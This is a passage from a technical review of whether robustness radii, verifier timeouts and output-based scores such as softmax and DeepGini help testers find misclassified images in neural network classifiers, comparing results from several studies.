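PGD training raised the fully connected network's mean radius more than eightfold and the time per image more than fourfold. A likely reason is that the search has to reach larger distances before it finds a counterexample, and more ReLU units are undecided at those distances. The time doesn't rise in proportion to the radius, though. For a larger fully connected network, PGD training quadrupled the mean radius but raised the time per image only from 5.0 to 5.7 hours.

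The convolutional network is the clearest example of inputs being harder to verify without being closer to a boundary. Its three versions have the same architecture and similar certified radii, but the PGD version took about 12 times as long to verify per image as the DiffAI version. The true radii may differ more than the certified ones, since the average gap between the largest proved ε and the smallest refuted ε was 0.037 for the PGD version and only 0.006 for the DiffAI version. But that would mean inputs to the PGD version, the hardest of the three to verify, are even further from a boundary.

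DiffAI's advantage probably comes from training the network to have tight bounds, which verification depends on. The bounds can be tight without the decision boundary being further from the input.

These comparisons between networks show that a long running time doesn't necessarily mean a small radius. But a tester ranks images for a single network, and the comparisons don't give the correlation between running time and radius within one network.

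### What current verifiers can handle

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tries to remove some influences on running time that are unrelated to the network. In 2025, eight teams entered, and there were 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Without such rules, a verifier could answer more queries because of a better machine or settings tuned to the test.

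In Bosman and colleagues' study, the 12 ordinary MNIST networks have between about 100 and 3,000 units and up to 2.9 million parameters, and the verifier found a certified radius for every image. The CIFAR-10 networks have between 6,000 and 62,000 units, and α,β-CROWN couldn't answer any query for between 19% and 62% of the test images, depending on the network and its training. The researchers say that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

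Many of these failures were errors rather than searches that ran out of time. One CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had five timeouts and 3,728 errors. The queries ran on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory and repeatedly ran out of it. An image that fails for this reason might be easy to verify on a card with more memory.

The number of parameters also predicts difficulty poorly. That CIFAR-10 network has 123,000 parameters, far fewer than the largest MNIST network, but it has 14,000 units. The difficulty for branch and bound depends on how many units are undecided in the ball, which varies with the image and ε as well as the network.

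### Savings from reusing work

Verifiers searching for a radius normally start each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues save the combinations of on and off units that the verifier has ruled out. If every image within 0.08 that has unit 3 on and unit 8 off keeps its label, then so does every such image within 0.04, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The verifier can therefore skip that combination in later queries with a smaller ε. It can't reuse the result for a larger ε, because the larger ball contains images that the earlier query didn't cover.

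On their fully connected MNIST network, this reduced the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a saving of 26%.

Bosman and colleagues run two queries on the same image at once, since the answer to one can make the other unnecessary. This cut the average wait per training image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds compared with running one query at a time, but used 25% more processor time.

BaVerLy, a verifier by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, shares work between images. It processes the ball around each image separately through the early layers, then combines the balls that the network treats similarly and verifies the remaining layers for all of them at once. Combining the balls at the input works poorly because even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart in L-infinity, so a region containing both balls also contains many irrelevant images. If the joint proof fails,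 BaVerLy removes a ball that may have caused the failure, checks it separately and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying images one by one, and up to 4.1 times as fast.

Which images time out depends on the setup, since an improvement to the software can turn a timeout into a proof. Elsaleh and colleagues determined the radius for fewer than one image in five. Bosman and colleagues tested 12 networks, which appear to include the network Elsaleh and colleagues used, and located the radius to within one step in about 97% of cases across all 12. They used a different verifier, a coarser step (0.002 instead of 0.001), and a limit of one hour per query.

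### Do timeouts predict misclassification?

A timeout could still be a useful warning of misclassification even if it gives little information about the distance to a boundary. For example, unusual images may leave more units undecided and also be more likely to be misclassified. Bosman and colleagues can't test this because they excluded misclassified images from the start.

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) has the same limitation in a different form. It covers 31 MNIST networks and 27 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 test images each and a limit of one hour per query. It divides the queries into robust, non-robust and unsolved, and counts every misclassified image as non-robust, so the error rate among unsolved images is zero by construction.

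This rule makes sense for measuring certified accuracy, but a tester can't apply it before labelling the images.

To answer the tester's question, researchers could start with labelled images and hide the labels. The verifier would check whether the predicted label stays the same under small changes to each image, regardless of whether it's right. The researchers would then reveal the labels and compare the error rates among images with proofs, counterexamples and timeouts.

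They would also have to compare timeouts with scores that take less compute. Suppose the verifier times out on 300 of the earlier tester's 10,000 images. If 15 of the 300 are misclassified, their error rate is 5%, the same as in the whole pool, and the timeouts don't help the tester choose images. If 90 are misclassified, the timeouts do help. But if the 300 images with the smallest margins include 120 errors, the tester can find more errors by selecting on margin, which requires only one run of the network per image and no verifier.

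König used 1,380 hours of processor time for 3,100 MNIST verification queries, or about 27 minutes per query. At that rate, one query for each of 10,000 images would take about 4,450 hours, which is half a year on one processor core. Queries that time out take the longest, because each one uses the entire time limit.

A tester has no good reason to label timed-out images first without evidence that they have a higher error rate. The bounds on an image's robustness radius are more useful than the fact that a query timed out. If an attack finds a counterexample at 0.004, the image is fragile however many queries timed out. If the verifier has proved robustness up to 0.1, a timeout at 0.12 doesn't make the image fragile.

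## Do misclassified inputs have smaller robustness radii?

In the studies that compare them, misclassified inputs have smaller radii on average than correctly classified ones. The two groups overlap, though, and the network classifies many fragile inputs correctly and some robust ones incorrectly. Whether the radius separates the groups better than the softmax probability, which takes only one run of the network, depends on the dataset.

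### Why errors might be near the boundary

Suppose a classifier has to tell two equally common classes apart from a single measurement x. The measurements in one class follow a bell curve centred at −1 and those in the other a bell curve centred at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best place for the decision boundary is x = 0. For an input at distance r from it, the probability of an error is

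P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(2r)).

The error rate is 50% at the boundary, 12% at r = 1 and 1.8% at r = 2. Errors tend to have small radii here because the classes overlap most around the boundary. But even the most fragile inputs, those at the boundary, are classified correctly half the time.

*Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes the related point that when classes touch, some inputs are arbitrarily close to the border between them and should not be expected to have large radii. Even a classifier that made no errors would therefore have fragile inputs.

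Image classifiers differ from this example in ways that could weaken the link. Some of their errors, like the barred 7 that a network classifies as a 2, don't come from overlap between classes. An image also has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the nearest boundary may lie in a direction along which natural images never vary. The distance to that boundary might then be a poor measure of how ambiguous the image is.

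### Certified radii on small networks

Liu and colleagues used ERAN, a verifier with a complete and an incomplete mode. For their smallest MNIST network, which has three hidden layers of 30 units and an accuracy of 95.82%, they computed exact radii for the first 100 test images it classifies correctly and the first 100 it misclassifies. The correctly classified images had much larger radii. The certified radii from the incomplete mode showed the same pattern.

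They then computed certified radii with the incomplete mode for 34 networks, but averaged over only the first 10 images of each kind. The mean was larger for correctly classified images on all 34. These five networks show the range:

| Network | Accuracy | Mean radius, right | Mean radius, wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 30 units, ReLU | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 | 4.1 |
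| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 units, ReLU | 97.70% | 0.0101 | 0.0054 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional, ReLU | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, ReLU | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, tanh | 70.68% | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 1.6 |

The fourfold gap on the first network is among the largest. On the last network, both means are smaller than 0.001, the precision of the search on the first network. The 34 results also aren't independent, because the first 10 correctly classified images will be nearly the same for every accurate MNIST network.

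Liu and colleagues also measured radii for adversarial examples. On MNIST, these were smaller than the radii of correctly classified images. On the CIFAR-10 network with ReLU units, the result depended on the attack. Examples from FGSM, the one-step attack, had mean radii of 0.0016 and 0.0017, almost the same as those of correctly classified images. Examples from two stronger attacks had mean radii of 0.0003 and 0.0002.

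The researchers attribute the FGSM result to the network's low accuracy, which they think leaves large "holes" for adversarial examples. The way the attacks work probably also contributes. The two stronger attacks search for the smallest change that flips the label, so their examples lie just beyond the decision boundary and have small radii. FGSM takes a step of fixed size and can end up well past the boundary. On the small MNIST network, FGSM examples with a step of 0.1 had larger radii than those with a step of 0.05, which fits this explanation.

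A tester with a pool of unaltered images should therefore look at the results for natural misclassifications and ignore those for adversarial examples. On that CIFAR-10 network, the mean robustness radius of naturally misclassified images was about half that of correctly classified ones.

### How many fragile inputs are wrong?

Even if misclassified inputs tend to have much smaller radii, a tester who selects inputs with small radii can still end up labeling mostly correctly classified ones, because these are so much more common. Liu and colleagues' convolutional MNIST network correctly classifies 98.62% of the test images, so out of 10,000 it gets 9,862 right and 138 wrong. They report the percentages of correctly classified and misclassified images with a certified radius below various thresholds. The table converts these percentages into counts per 10,000 test images.

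| Threshold | Wrong images below it | Right images below it | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 66%, or 91 | 2%, or 197 | 32% |
| 0.010 | 75%, or 104 | 3%, or 296 | 26% |
| 0.012 | 89%, or 123 | 8%, or 789 | 13% |
| 0.014 | 97%, or 134 | 13%, or 1,282 | 9% |
| 0.016 | 100%, or 138 | 24%, or 2,367 | 6% |

A threshold of 0.010 catches 75% of the errors and only 3% of the correctly classified images, but about three quarters of the images below it are still correctly classified. Labelling these images is still much better than labelling at random, since 26% of them are misclassified, compared with 1.4% of the whole test set. A tester who labels 200 of the 400 images below the threshold would expect to find about 52 errors, compared with about three in a random 200 from the whole set.

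The counts and shares are calculated from small samples, and the two percentages in each row aren't equally reliable. The figure for misclassified images should be close to the truth for this test set because the sample covers 100 of only 138. For correctly classified images, the sample is 100 of 9,862, and a result of three in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Across that range, the share of images below the threshold that are misclassified would fall from 63% to 11%. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with 100 randomly chosen images of each kind and got 80% and 4%, which gives a share of 22%.

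A fixed threshold also saves time. The tester only needs to know whether the verifier can prove robustness at 0.010, so one query per image replaces the binary search for the radius. Queries on this network took 0.23 seconds on average, or about 39 minutes for 10,000 images.

Liu and colleagues compared the radius only with CLEVER, the estimate based on random samples, which separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones less clearly than the verifier's radii did. They didn't compare it with softmax probability, which might have revealed just as many errors.

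### Estimated radii on larger networks

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, compare the radius with softmax probability on networks too large for exact verification. They estimate the radius with attacks, so none of their values is proven.

Their main estimate, RR-BS, takes three steps:

1. Compute how the loss for the predicted label changes with each pixel, and keep only the sign. This gives a direction in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount.
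2. Move the image in this direction, doubling the distance until the predicted label changes.
3. Use binary search between the last two distances to find where it changes.

This takes one backward pass, to find the direction, and up to 25 forward passes. A quicker version, RR-Fast, needs only two forward passes because it extrapolates from how the logits change over one small step.

Yan and Weng also trained the networks with a method they call radius aware training (RAT), which adds a second loss computed on slightly altered training images. The alteration makes an image harder to classify if the network gets it right, as in adversarial training, and easier if the network gets it wrong. This is meant to move the decision boundary away from correctly classified images and towards misclassified ones.

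The next table compares the two scores on networks trained this way. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes. The last two columns give the percentage of correctly classified images that a tester would have to label to catch 95% of the misclassified ones.

| Dataset and network | AUROC, radius | AUROC, softmax | Right images labelled, radius | Right images labelled, softmax |
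|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.9585 | 0.9373 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.9480 | 0.9412 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.8928 | 0.8935 | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.8635 | 0.8693 | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.8465 | 0.8679 | 53.1% | 47.4% |

The radius is better than softmax on CIFAR-10, about as good on CIFAR-100, and worse on ImageNet. Yan and Weng write that their method consistently outperforms other confidence scores, but they count RAT with either score as their method, so their claim is about the training as well as the score and doesn't mean that the radius always beats softmax on the same network.

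Ranking by radius instead of softmax could save a tester a lot of labeling on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, which has an accuracy of 97.6% and so misclassifies 240 of 10,000 images. To catch 228 of them, the tester would have to label about 1,340 correctly classified images when ranking by radius and about 3,300 when ranking by softmax. But the saving is very uncertain, because the softmax percentage had a standard deviation of almost 20 points over three runs.

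It isn't clear why the order reverses on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, many correctly classified images might be close to a boundary with a similar class, such as another breed of dog. Or the one-step attack might estimate the radius poorly on larger images. Running a stronger attack on the same ImageNet network would help tell these explanations apart.

Some of the radius's advantage over softmax on CIFAR-10 seems to exist without RAT. The radius had an AUROC of 0.9261 on a WideResNet with standard training. In the main comparison, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.8980 on a standard WideResNet, but the two figures come from separate experiments and the training may have differed. ODIN, a modified softmax score, reached 0.9132 in the main comparison, so a tester can get part of the improvement by adjusting softmax.

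Yan and Weng think the radius helps because networks are often overconfident. They tested this by keeping only images whose top softmax probability exceeded a threshold, then raising the threshold. Every score became worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions, but the radius declined least. If this holds generally, the radius can catch some high-confidence errors that a tester who ranks inputs by softmax probability would check last.

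Yan and Weng also tested images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, after tuning the scores on clean images. Their method had a higher AUROC than the baselines for every kind. These images are closer to what a tester faces than the standard test sets are, since new images often differ in quality from the training data. Tuning requires labels, however, and they used a fifth of the test images for it. The radius has only one setting to tune, and its performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 changed little when they varied that setting.

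### Why more precise radii barely improve detection

If the radius is useful, a more accurate estimate of it might find more errors. Yan and Weng compared five estimates on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained with RAT. DeepFool repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation and moves the image to the boundary of that approximation. FAB is another attack that searches for the closest adversarial example. The last version of RR-BS uses PGD instead of the one-step attack.

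| Score | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.9373 | 2.36 | 952 |
| RR-Fast | 0.9574 | 1.53 | 825 |
| RR-BS, one-step attack | 0.9585 | 1.60 | 60 |
| DeepFool | 0.9583 | 1.42 | 6 |
| FAB | 0.9634 | 1.27 | 18 |
| RR-BS, PGD attack | 0.9649 | 1.14 | 9 |

The AUROCs of the radius estimates differ by less than 0.008, but the fastest method processes more than 100 times as many images per second as the slowest. At these speeds, 10,000 images take about 12 seconds with RR-Fast and 19 minutes with the PGD version, on two graphics cards.

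AUROC depends only on the order of the images by radius. If an attack always overestimated the radius by a factor of two, the order and the AUROC would be the same as with exact radii. An error in the estimate matters only if it changes the order of a misclassified image and a correctly classified one. Suppose a misclassified image has a true radius of 0.001 and a correctly classified image has one of 0.004. If an attack estimates the first radius as 0.003 and the second exactly, the first estimate is three times too large, but the misclassified image still has the smaller estimated radius.

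Computing radii more precisely also can't help detect misclassified images that are far from the decision boundary, since they would rank among the least suspect even with exact radii.

AURC, the other measure in the table, does improve noticeably with better estimates. It is the error rate among the k most trusted images, averaged over every k, so an error on a highly trusted image counts in almost all of these error rates. With n images ranked from most to least trusted, an error at position k adds about ln(n/k)/n to AURC. With 10,000 images, an error at position 100 adds about 460 times as much as one at position 9,900.

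The PGD attack lowers AURC by 29% compared with the one-step attack, but hardly changes the percentage of correctly classified images a tester must label to catch 95% of errors (13.5% instead of 13.7%). This suggests that PGD mainly improves the ranking of the few errors that the one-step attack had placed among the most trusted images. That improvement matters to somebody deciding which predictions to accept without checking, but a tester who labels the 200 most suspect images would probably notice little difference.

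None of these estimates comes from a verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how well exact radii would do on the same network. The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues' small network, where exact and certified radii differed in similar ways between correctly classified and misclassified images. CLEVER gave weaker results on their networks, which shows that a poor enough estimate does affect the separation.

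### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes radii larger, but that doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. Yan and Weng measured its effect on a ResNet18, using a dataset they don't name. They also tried the reverse, altering every training image to make it easier to classify. The table below gives median radii in units of 0.0001.

| Training | Median radius, right | Median radius, wrong | AUROC |
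|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.8293 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.8249 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.8246 |

Adversarial training increased the median radius by a factor of 3.7 for correctly classified images and 2.9 for misclassified ones. This widened the gap between the medians considerably and raised their ratio from 5.3 to 6.8, but AUROC stayed almost the same. Multiplying every radius by the same factor would widen the gap without changing the order of the images or the AUROC. The medians also don't show how much the two groups overlap, so a ratio between averages, like those from Liu and colleagues, is a poor predictor of how well a ranking will work.

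A tester who flags inputs with radii below a fixed threshold would still have to change that threshold after adversarial training. A threshold of 3 units would flag more than half of the misclassified images on the standard network, where their median radius is 1.67, but fewer than half on the adversarially trained network, where it is 4.91.

Yan and Weng explain the unchanged AUROC by saying that adversarial training treats right and wrong images alike, so the radii of both grow. But their other experiment, on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, gave a different result:

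| Training | AUROC, radius | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9261 | 0.0053 |
| Adversarial | 0.9548 | 0.0069 |
| Reversed | 0.9503 | 0.0077 |
| RAT | 0.9585 | 0.0034 |

Here adversarial training clearly improved the separation, but RAT's further gain of 0.0037 is smaller than the variation between runs. The reversed training helped almost as much, although it shrank the radii on the ResNet18. If two kinds of training with opposite effects on the radii both help, the size of the radii is unlikely to be the reason. Something they share, such as the additional loss on altered images, might explain the improvement.

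The two experiments used different architectures, and the dataset in one of them is unknown, so we can't tell from these results when adversarial training will help. A tester with an adversarially trained network would need to label a small random sample and check.

### Evidence from other groups

Other researchers have found the same difference in radii with other attacks. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate how far images were from the decision boundary, for fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Misclassified images were significantly closer on average, with both standard and adversarial training.

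They also found that after the first pass through the training data, the boundary moved closer to the images while accuracy was still improving, and that the already small distances of misclassified images shrank further. A radius of 0.01 can therefore be large for one version of a network and small for another, so a tester should compare radii only within the same version.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, provide evidence on how errors are spread across a robustness ranking, which an average can't show. They used an attack to estimate each test image's L2 distance to the decision boundary, sorted the images by distance and divided them into ten equal groups. They tested one network each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. Accuracy rose with distance on all three datasets,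 so a tester who started with the most fragile tenth would find more errors than by choosing images at random.

The softmax probability of the predicted class rose with distance too, so softmax already provides much of the radius's information about errors. But the average probability was higher than the accuracy in every group, generally by the most for fragile images. If two images have the same softmax probability, the more fragile one might therefore be more likely to be misclassified. Qin and colleagues didn't test this directly, since they grouped the images by distance alone. On ImageNet, the most fragile group was an exception, with an average probability relatively close to its accuracy. If softmax is less misleading for fragile images there, the radius adds less information, which would fit with its poor performance on ImageNet in Yan and Weng's experiments.

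*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) uses optimisation to find the closest point at which a network's output switches between two classes, and concludes that the distance to this point is a much more reliable sign of correctness than the softmax score. The later results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet show that this doesn't hold for every network and dataset, at least when the distance is measured with an attack.

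None of these studies repeats Yan and Weng's comparison on the same networks, and none uses a verifier, so the evidence from verifiers still comes from one group. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification* (2023), a later publication of Liu and colleagues' work, shares four of its five authors with the 2020 paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

A tester could also combine distance with softmax. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tried this with a different kind of distance, between an image's internal activations and the average activations of a class. Adding this distance to the softmax score made the ranking worse, mainly among the more confident predictions, even though its rank correlation with softmax probability was only about 0.39, which seems to leave room for new information. The paper suggests that the part of the distance that softmax didn't capture was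 mostly noise.

This result doesn't carry over directly to the robustness radius, which measures changes to the input, and the paper limits its conclusion to one simple distance. But the result shows that a score can differ considerably from softmax without helping to find errors. To test whether the radius helps, researchers would have to compare the error rates of fragile and robust images with similar softmax probabilities.

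## How selection scores relate to the robustness radius

Most selection scores depend on a network's outputs or internal activations, while the robustness radius is a distance between inputs. In a linear model with two classes, the radius and the softmax scores rank images in the same order. In a deep network the orders can differ, because the same small change to the input affects the outputs much more for some images than for others.

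### The main scores

In this table, p₁ is the highest softmax probability, and f₁ and f₂ are the highest and second-highest logits. The last column shows which images a tester would label first.

| Score | Formula | Uses | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | p₁ | Outputs | Lowest |
| Margin | f₁ − f₂ | Outputs | Lowest |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | Outputs | Highest |
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | Outputs | Highest |
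| Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) | −ln(density of the activations) | Internal activations | Highest |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) | distance to own class / distance to other classes | Internal activations | Highest |
| Neuron sensitivity | total change in activations | Internal activations | Highest |
| DeepFool distance | size of the change that flips the label | Input-space distance | Lowest |

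The earlier example image, with logits of 5.0, 3.0 and 0.5, has a maximum probability of 0.87, a margin of 2.0, an entropy of 0.42 and a DeepGini score of 0.23. Entropy and DeepGini both measure how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. The DeepGini score, which *DeepGini* (2019) introduced, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax probabilities differ. Some papers, including *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026), use "margin" for the difference between the top two probabilities, which is 0.75 here.

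Surprise adequacy compares an image's activations with those of the training images. For LSA, the tester fits a probability density to the activations of training images in the predicted class, and an image whose activations fall where the density is low gets a high score. DSA is the distance from the image's activations to those of the nearest training image in the predicted class, divided by the distance to those of the nearest training image in any other class. A third version, MDSA, measures how far the activations are from the average of the predicted class, relative to how much that class varies. CertPri, a later selection method, also uses distances between activations.

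Neuron sensitivity measures how much a network's activations change when a tester alters the image, for example by rotating or blurring it. In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) add up the absolute changes over many units. If one unit goes from 0.4 to 0.3 and another from 0.5 to 0.3, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. To save time, they count only the most sensitive 10% of units.

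Among the 5% of images with the highest sensitivity, a small MNIST network misclassified 81.8%. But the researchers had shifted, rotated, blurred or similarly altered the digits in the pool, and the score measures the response to the same kinds of alterations. The score might work less well on unaltered images.

Neuron coverage isn't in the table because it describes a whole set of inputs rather than a single image.

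### From margin to radius

Let m(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus that of another class, and let g be its gradient, which lists how fast m changes with each pixel. For a small change δ to the image,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ.

Under the L-infinity norm, the margin falls fastest when each pixel changes by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces it by ε × Σ|gᵢ|. Under the L2 norm, the margin falls fastest when the input moves directly opposite the gradient, which reduces it by ε × √(Σgᵢ²). In both cases, ε is multiplied by the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖\*, so the margin reaches zero when ε = m/‖g‖\*.

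A network with more than two classes has one such distance for each other class j, and the smallest of them estimates the radius:

R(x) ≈ minⱼ mⱼ(x) / ‖∇mⱼ(x)‖\*.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, use this formula for distances between activations in the last hidden layer. It is exact there because the logits are a linear function of those activations. For distances between inputs to a ReLU network, it is exact if no unit switches on or off within the estimated distance. Otherwise the gradient changes, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

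DeepFool uses this formula for each of its linear approximations, recomputing the margins and gradients after every step. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the radius, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats robustness curves from such attacks as estimates.

In a linear model with two classes, the margin m(x) is w·x + b for images on one side of the boundary and −(w·x + b) for images on the other. The gradient norm is ‖w‖\* for every image, so R = m/‖w‖\*. The top probability is p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the DeepGini score is 2p₁(1 − p₁), which falls as the margin grows. Ranking images by smallest radius, smallest margin or highest DeepGini score therefore gives the same order.

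This argument assumes that the gradient norm is the same for every image, which is false for deep networks. It also assumes that the margin determines the DeepGini score, which is false with more than two classes.

### When the rankings disagree

Suppose a deep network with two classes gives these results for two images, with distances in L-infinity:

| Image | Margin | Gradient norm | Estimated radius | Top probability | DeepGini |
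|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

A tester who ranks by radius labels A first, and one who ranks by DeepGini labels B first. A's margin is twice as large as B's, but it shrinks five times as fast when the image changes.

If a failure is a label change within 0.03, A is a failure and B isn't, so the radius gives the right order. If a failure is a misclassification, these numbers don't settle which image is the better choice. If the softmax probabilities matched the true error rates, A would have a 12% chance of being wrong and B a 27% chance. But the networks Qin and colleagues tested were generally most overconfident about fragile images, so A's real risk could be well above 12%.

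Neuron sensitivity resembles the gradient norm more than the radius because it measures how much the network responds to a change without comparing that response with the margin. An image with a high sensitivity score can still be far from the boundary if its margin is large enough. The tester also chooses the change, such as a rotation, in advance, whereas the radius depends on the worst possible change.

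With three or more classes, even scores based on the same softmax probabilities can disagree:

| Image | Probabilities | Margin | Maximum probability | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50%, 49%, 1% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| D | 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

C is more suspect by margin and maximum probability because its top two classes are almost tied. D is more suspect by entropy and DeepGini because the network spreads more of its probability over the other classes. If all gradient norms were equal, C would have a far smaller radius than D, but DeepGini would still rank D first.

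### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. Testers usually use it to bring the probabilities closer to the network's real accuracy, and they pick T using labelled images.

Like doubling the logits earlier, dividing them by T changes no labels and doesn't move the decision boundary, so every radius stays the same. In the first-order formula, T divides both the margin and the gradient norm, so it cancels. With T = 2, image A's margin falls to 1 and its gradient norm to 50. Its estimated radius stays at 0.02, but its DeepGini score rises from 0.21 to 0.39.

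Temperature scaling changes the DeepGini scores, but it can change their order only when there are more than two classes. If T = 0.5, which doubles every logit, the scores of C and D become 0.50 and 0.31, so C is now the more suspect image. Two networks can therefore have the same label and the same radius for every input and still produce different DeepGini rankings.

### Distances between activations

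Each layer of a network can stretch some differences between images and shrink others. In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) changed 32 food photographs very slightly, each in a direction chosen to alter an 18-layer network's output as much as possible. The average difference per number grew about 747-fold between input and output. Differences can also shrink, as when Jacobsen and colleagues' reversible network gave identical logits to images that looked completely different.

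If the network multiplied every distance by 747, ranking images by their distance to the boundary would give the same order in activation space as in input space. The two rankings differ when the factor varies between images or directions.

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that limiting how much the network stretches distances doesn't guarantee that margin and radius rank images in the same order either. Suppose the margin can never change by more than 100 times the change in the input. Image A, with a radius of 0.02, can then have a margin of at most 2, and image B, with a radius of 0.05, can have a margin of at most 5. If their margins are 2 and 1, both satisfy the limit, but A has the larger margin and the smaller radius. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the rankings will match if the network scales distances by a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary.

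DSA and LSA use activations to measure an image's distance or similarity to training images, so neither measures distance to the boundary, even among activations. An image can have activations unlike anything in the training data and still be far from the point where its label would change.

### How well the scores track measured radii

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) compares DeepGini scores with robustness radii on 12 MNIST networks, apparently using 25 images for each. It reports Pearson's correlation, which is −1 if one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises. The correlation between DeepGini scores and certified radii from ERAN ranged from −0.27 to −0.60 on the six fully connected networks and from −0.61 to −0.73 on the six convolutional ones. Images with higher DeepGini scores therefore tended to have smaller certified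 radii.

These figures are rough because they come from so few images. For example, a correlation of −0.34 among 25 images is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.65 to slightly above zero. Also, Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, which isn't quite the same as whether two rankings agree.

The paper also reports that its radius estimate correlates most strongly with DeepGini on networks trained with defences, and treats this as evidence that the estimate is better than the alternatives. That doesn't follow, because exact radii need not correlate strongly with DeepGini. The estimate's correlations on these four networks are also within about 0.06 of those for the certified radii.

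Ngnawé and colleagues have far more data, but only for networks trained to be robust. They estimated each test image's radius with the FAB attack and used Kendall's correlation to compare the ranking by radius with the ranking by margin. This correlation is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.75 means they agree on 87.5% of pairs.

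| Dataset | Networks | Images per network | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17 | 10,000 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, two exceptions | 2 | 10,000 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 10,000 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 1,000 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

On most of these networks, running the network once on each image gives a ranking close to the one by radius, so an attack or a verifier has less to add. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the margin to decide which images are worth verifying.

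The two exceptions were networks trained with methods designed to enlarge the radius directly. On the one with the weaker correlation, a tester who used the margin to catch 95% of the images with radii below 8/255 would also flag 83% of the images with larger radii. On the CIFAR-10 network with the highest correlation, the figure was 13%.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the last layer caused the mismatch by replacing the margin with the exact distance to the decision boundary in the space of the last hidden layer's activations. This raised the lowest correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32, so most of the mismatch must arise in earlier layers. They then trained a small network to predict the radius from the activations, using 5,000 images whose radii they had estimated by attack. Its predictions had correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with the radius on the two exceptional networks, so the activations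 evidently contain information about the radius that the margin omits.

It is uncertain how far this applies to networks with standard training. Ngnawé and colleagues say that the radius may not be meaningful for these networks, because an attack at the usual ε succeeds on every image. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) takes the same view. The objection is sound for a yes-or-no test at a fixed ε, but ranking images requires only that their radii differ. For example, ranking by radius was informative on Yan and Weng's ResNet18 with standard training, even though the radii were tiny.

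### How well the scores track misclassification

A score can correlate strongly with the radius and still predict errors poorly, so researchers have also compared scores with misclassification directly. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019), an influential early comparison, used one CIFAR-10 network with 92.3% accuracy and one Fashion-MNIST network with 92.9%.

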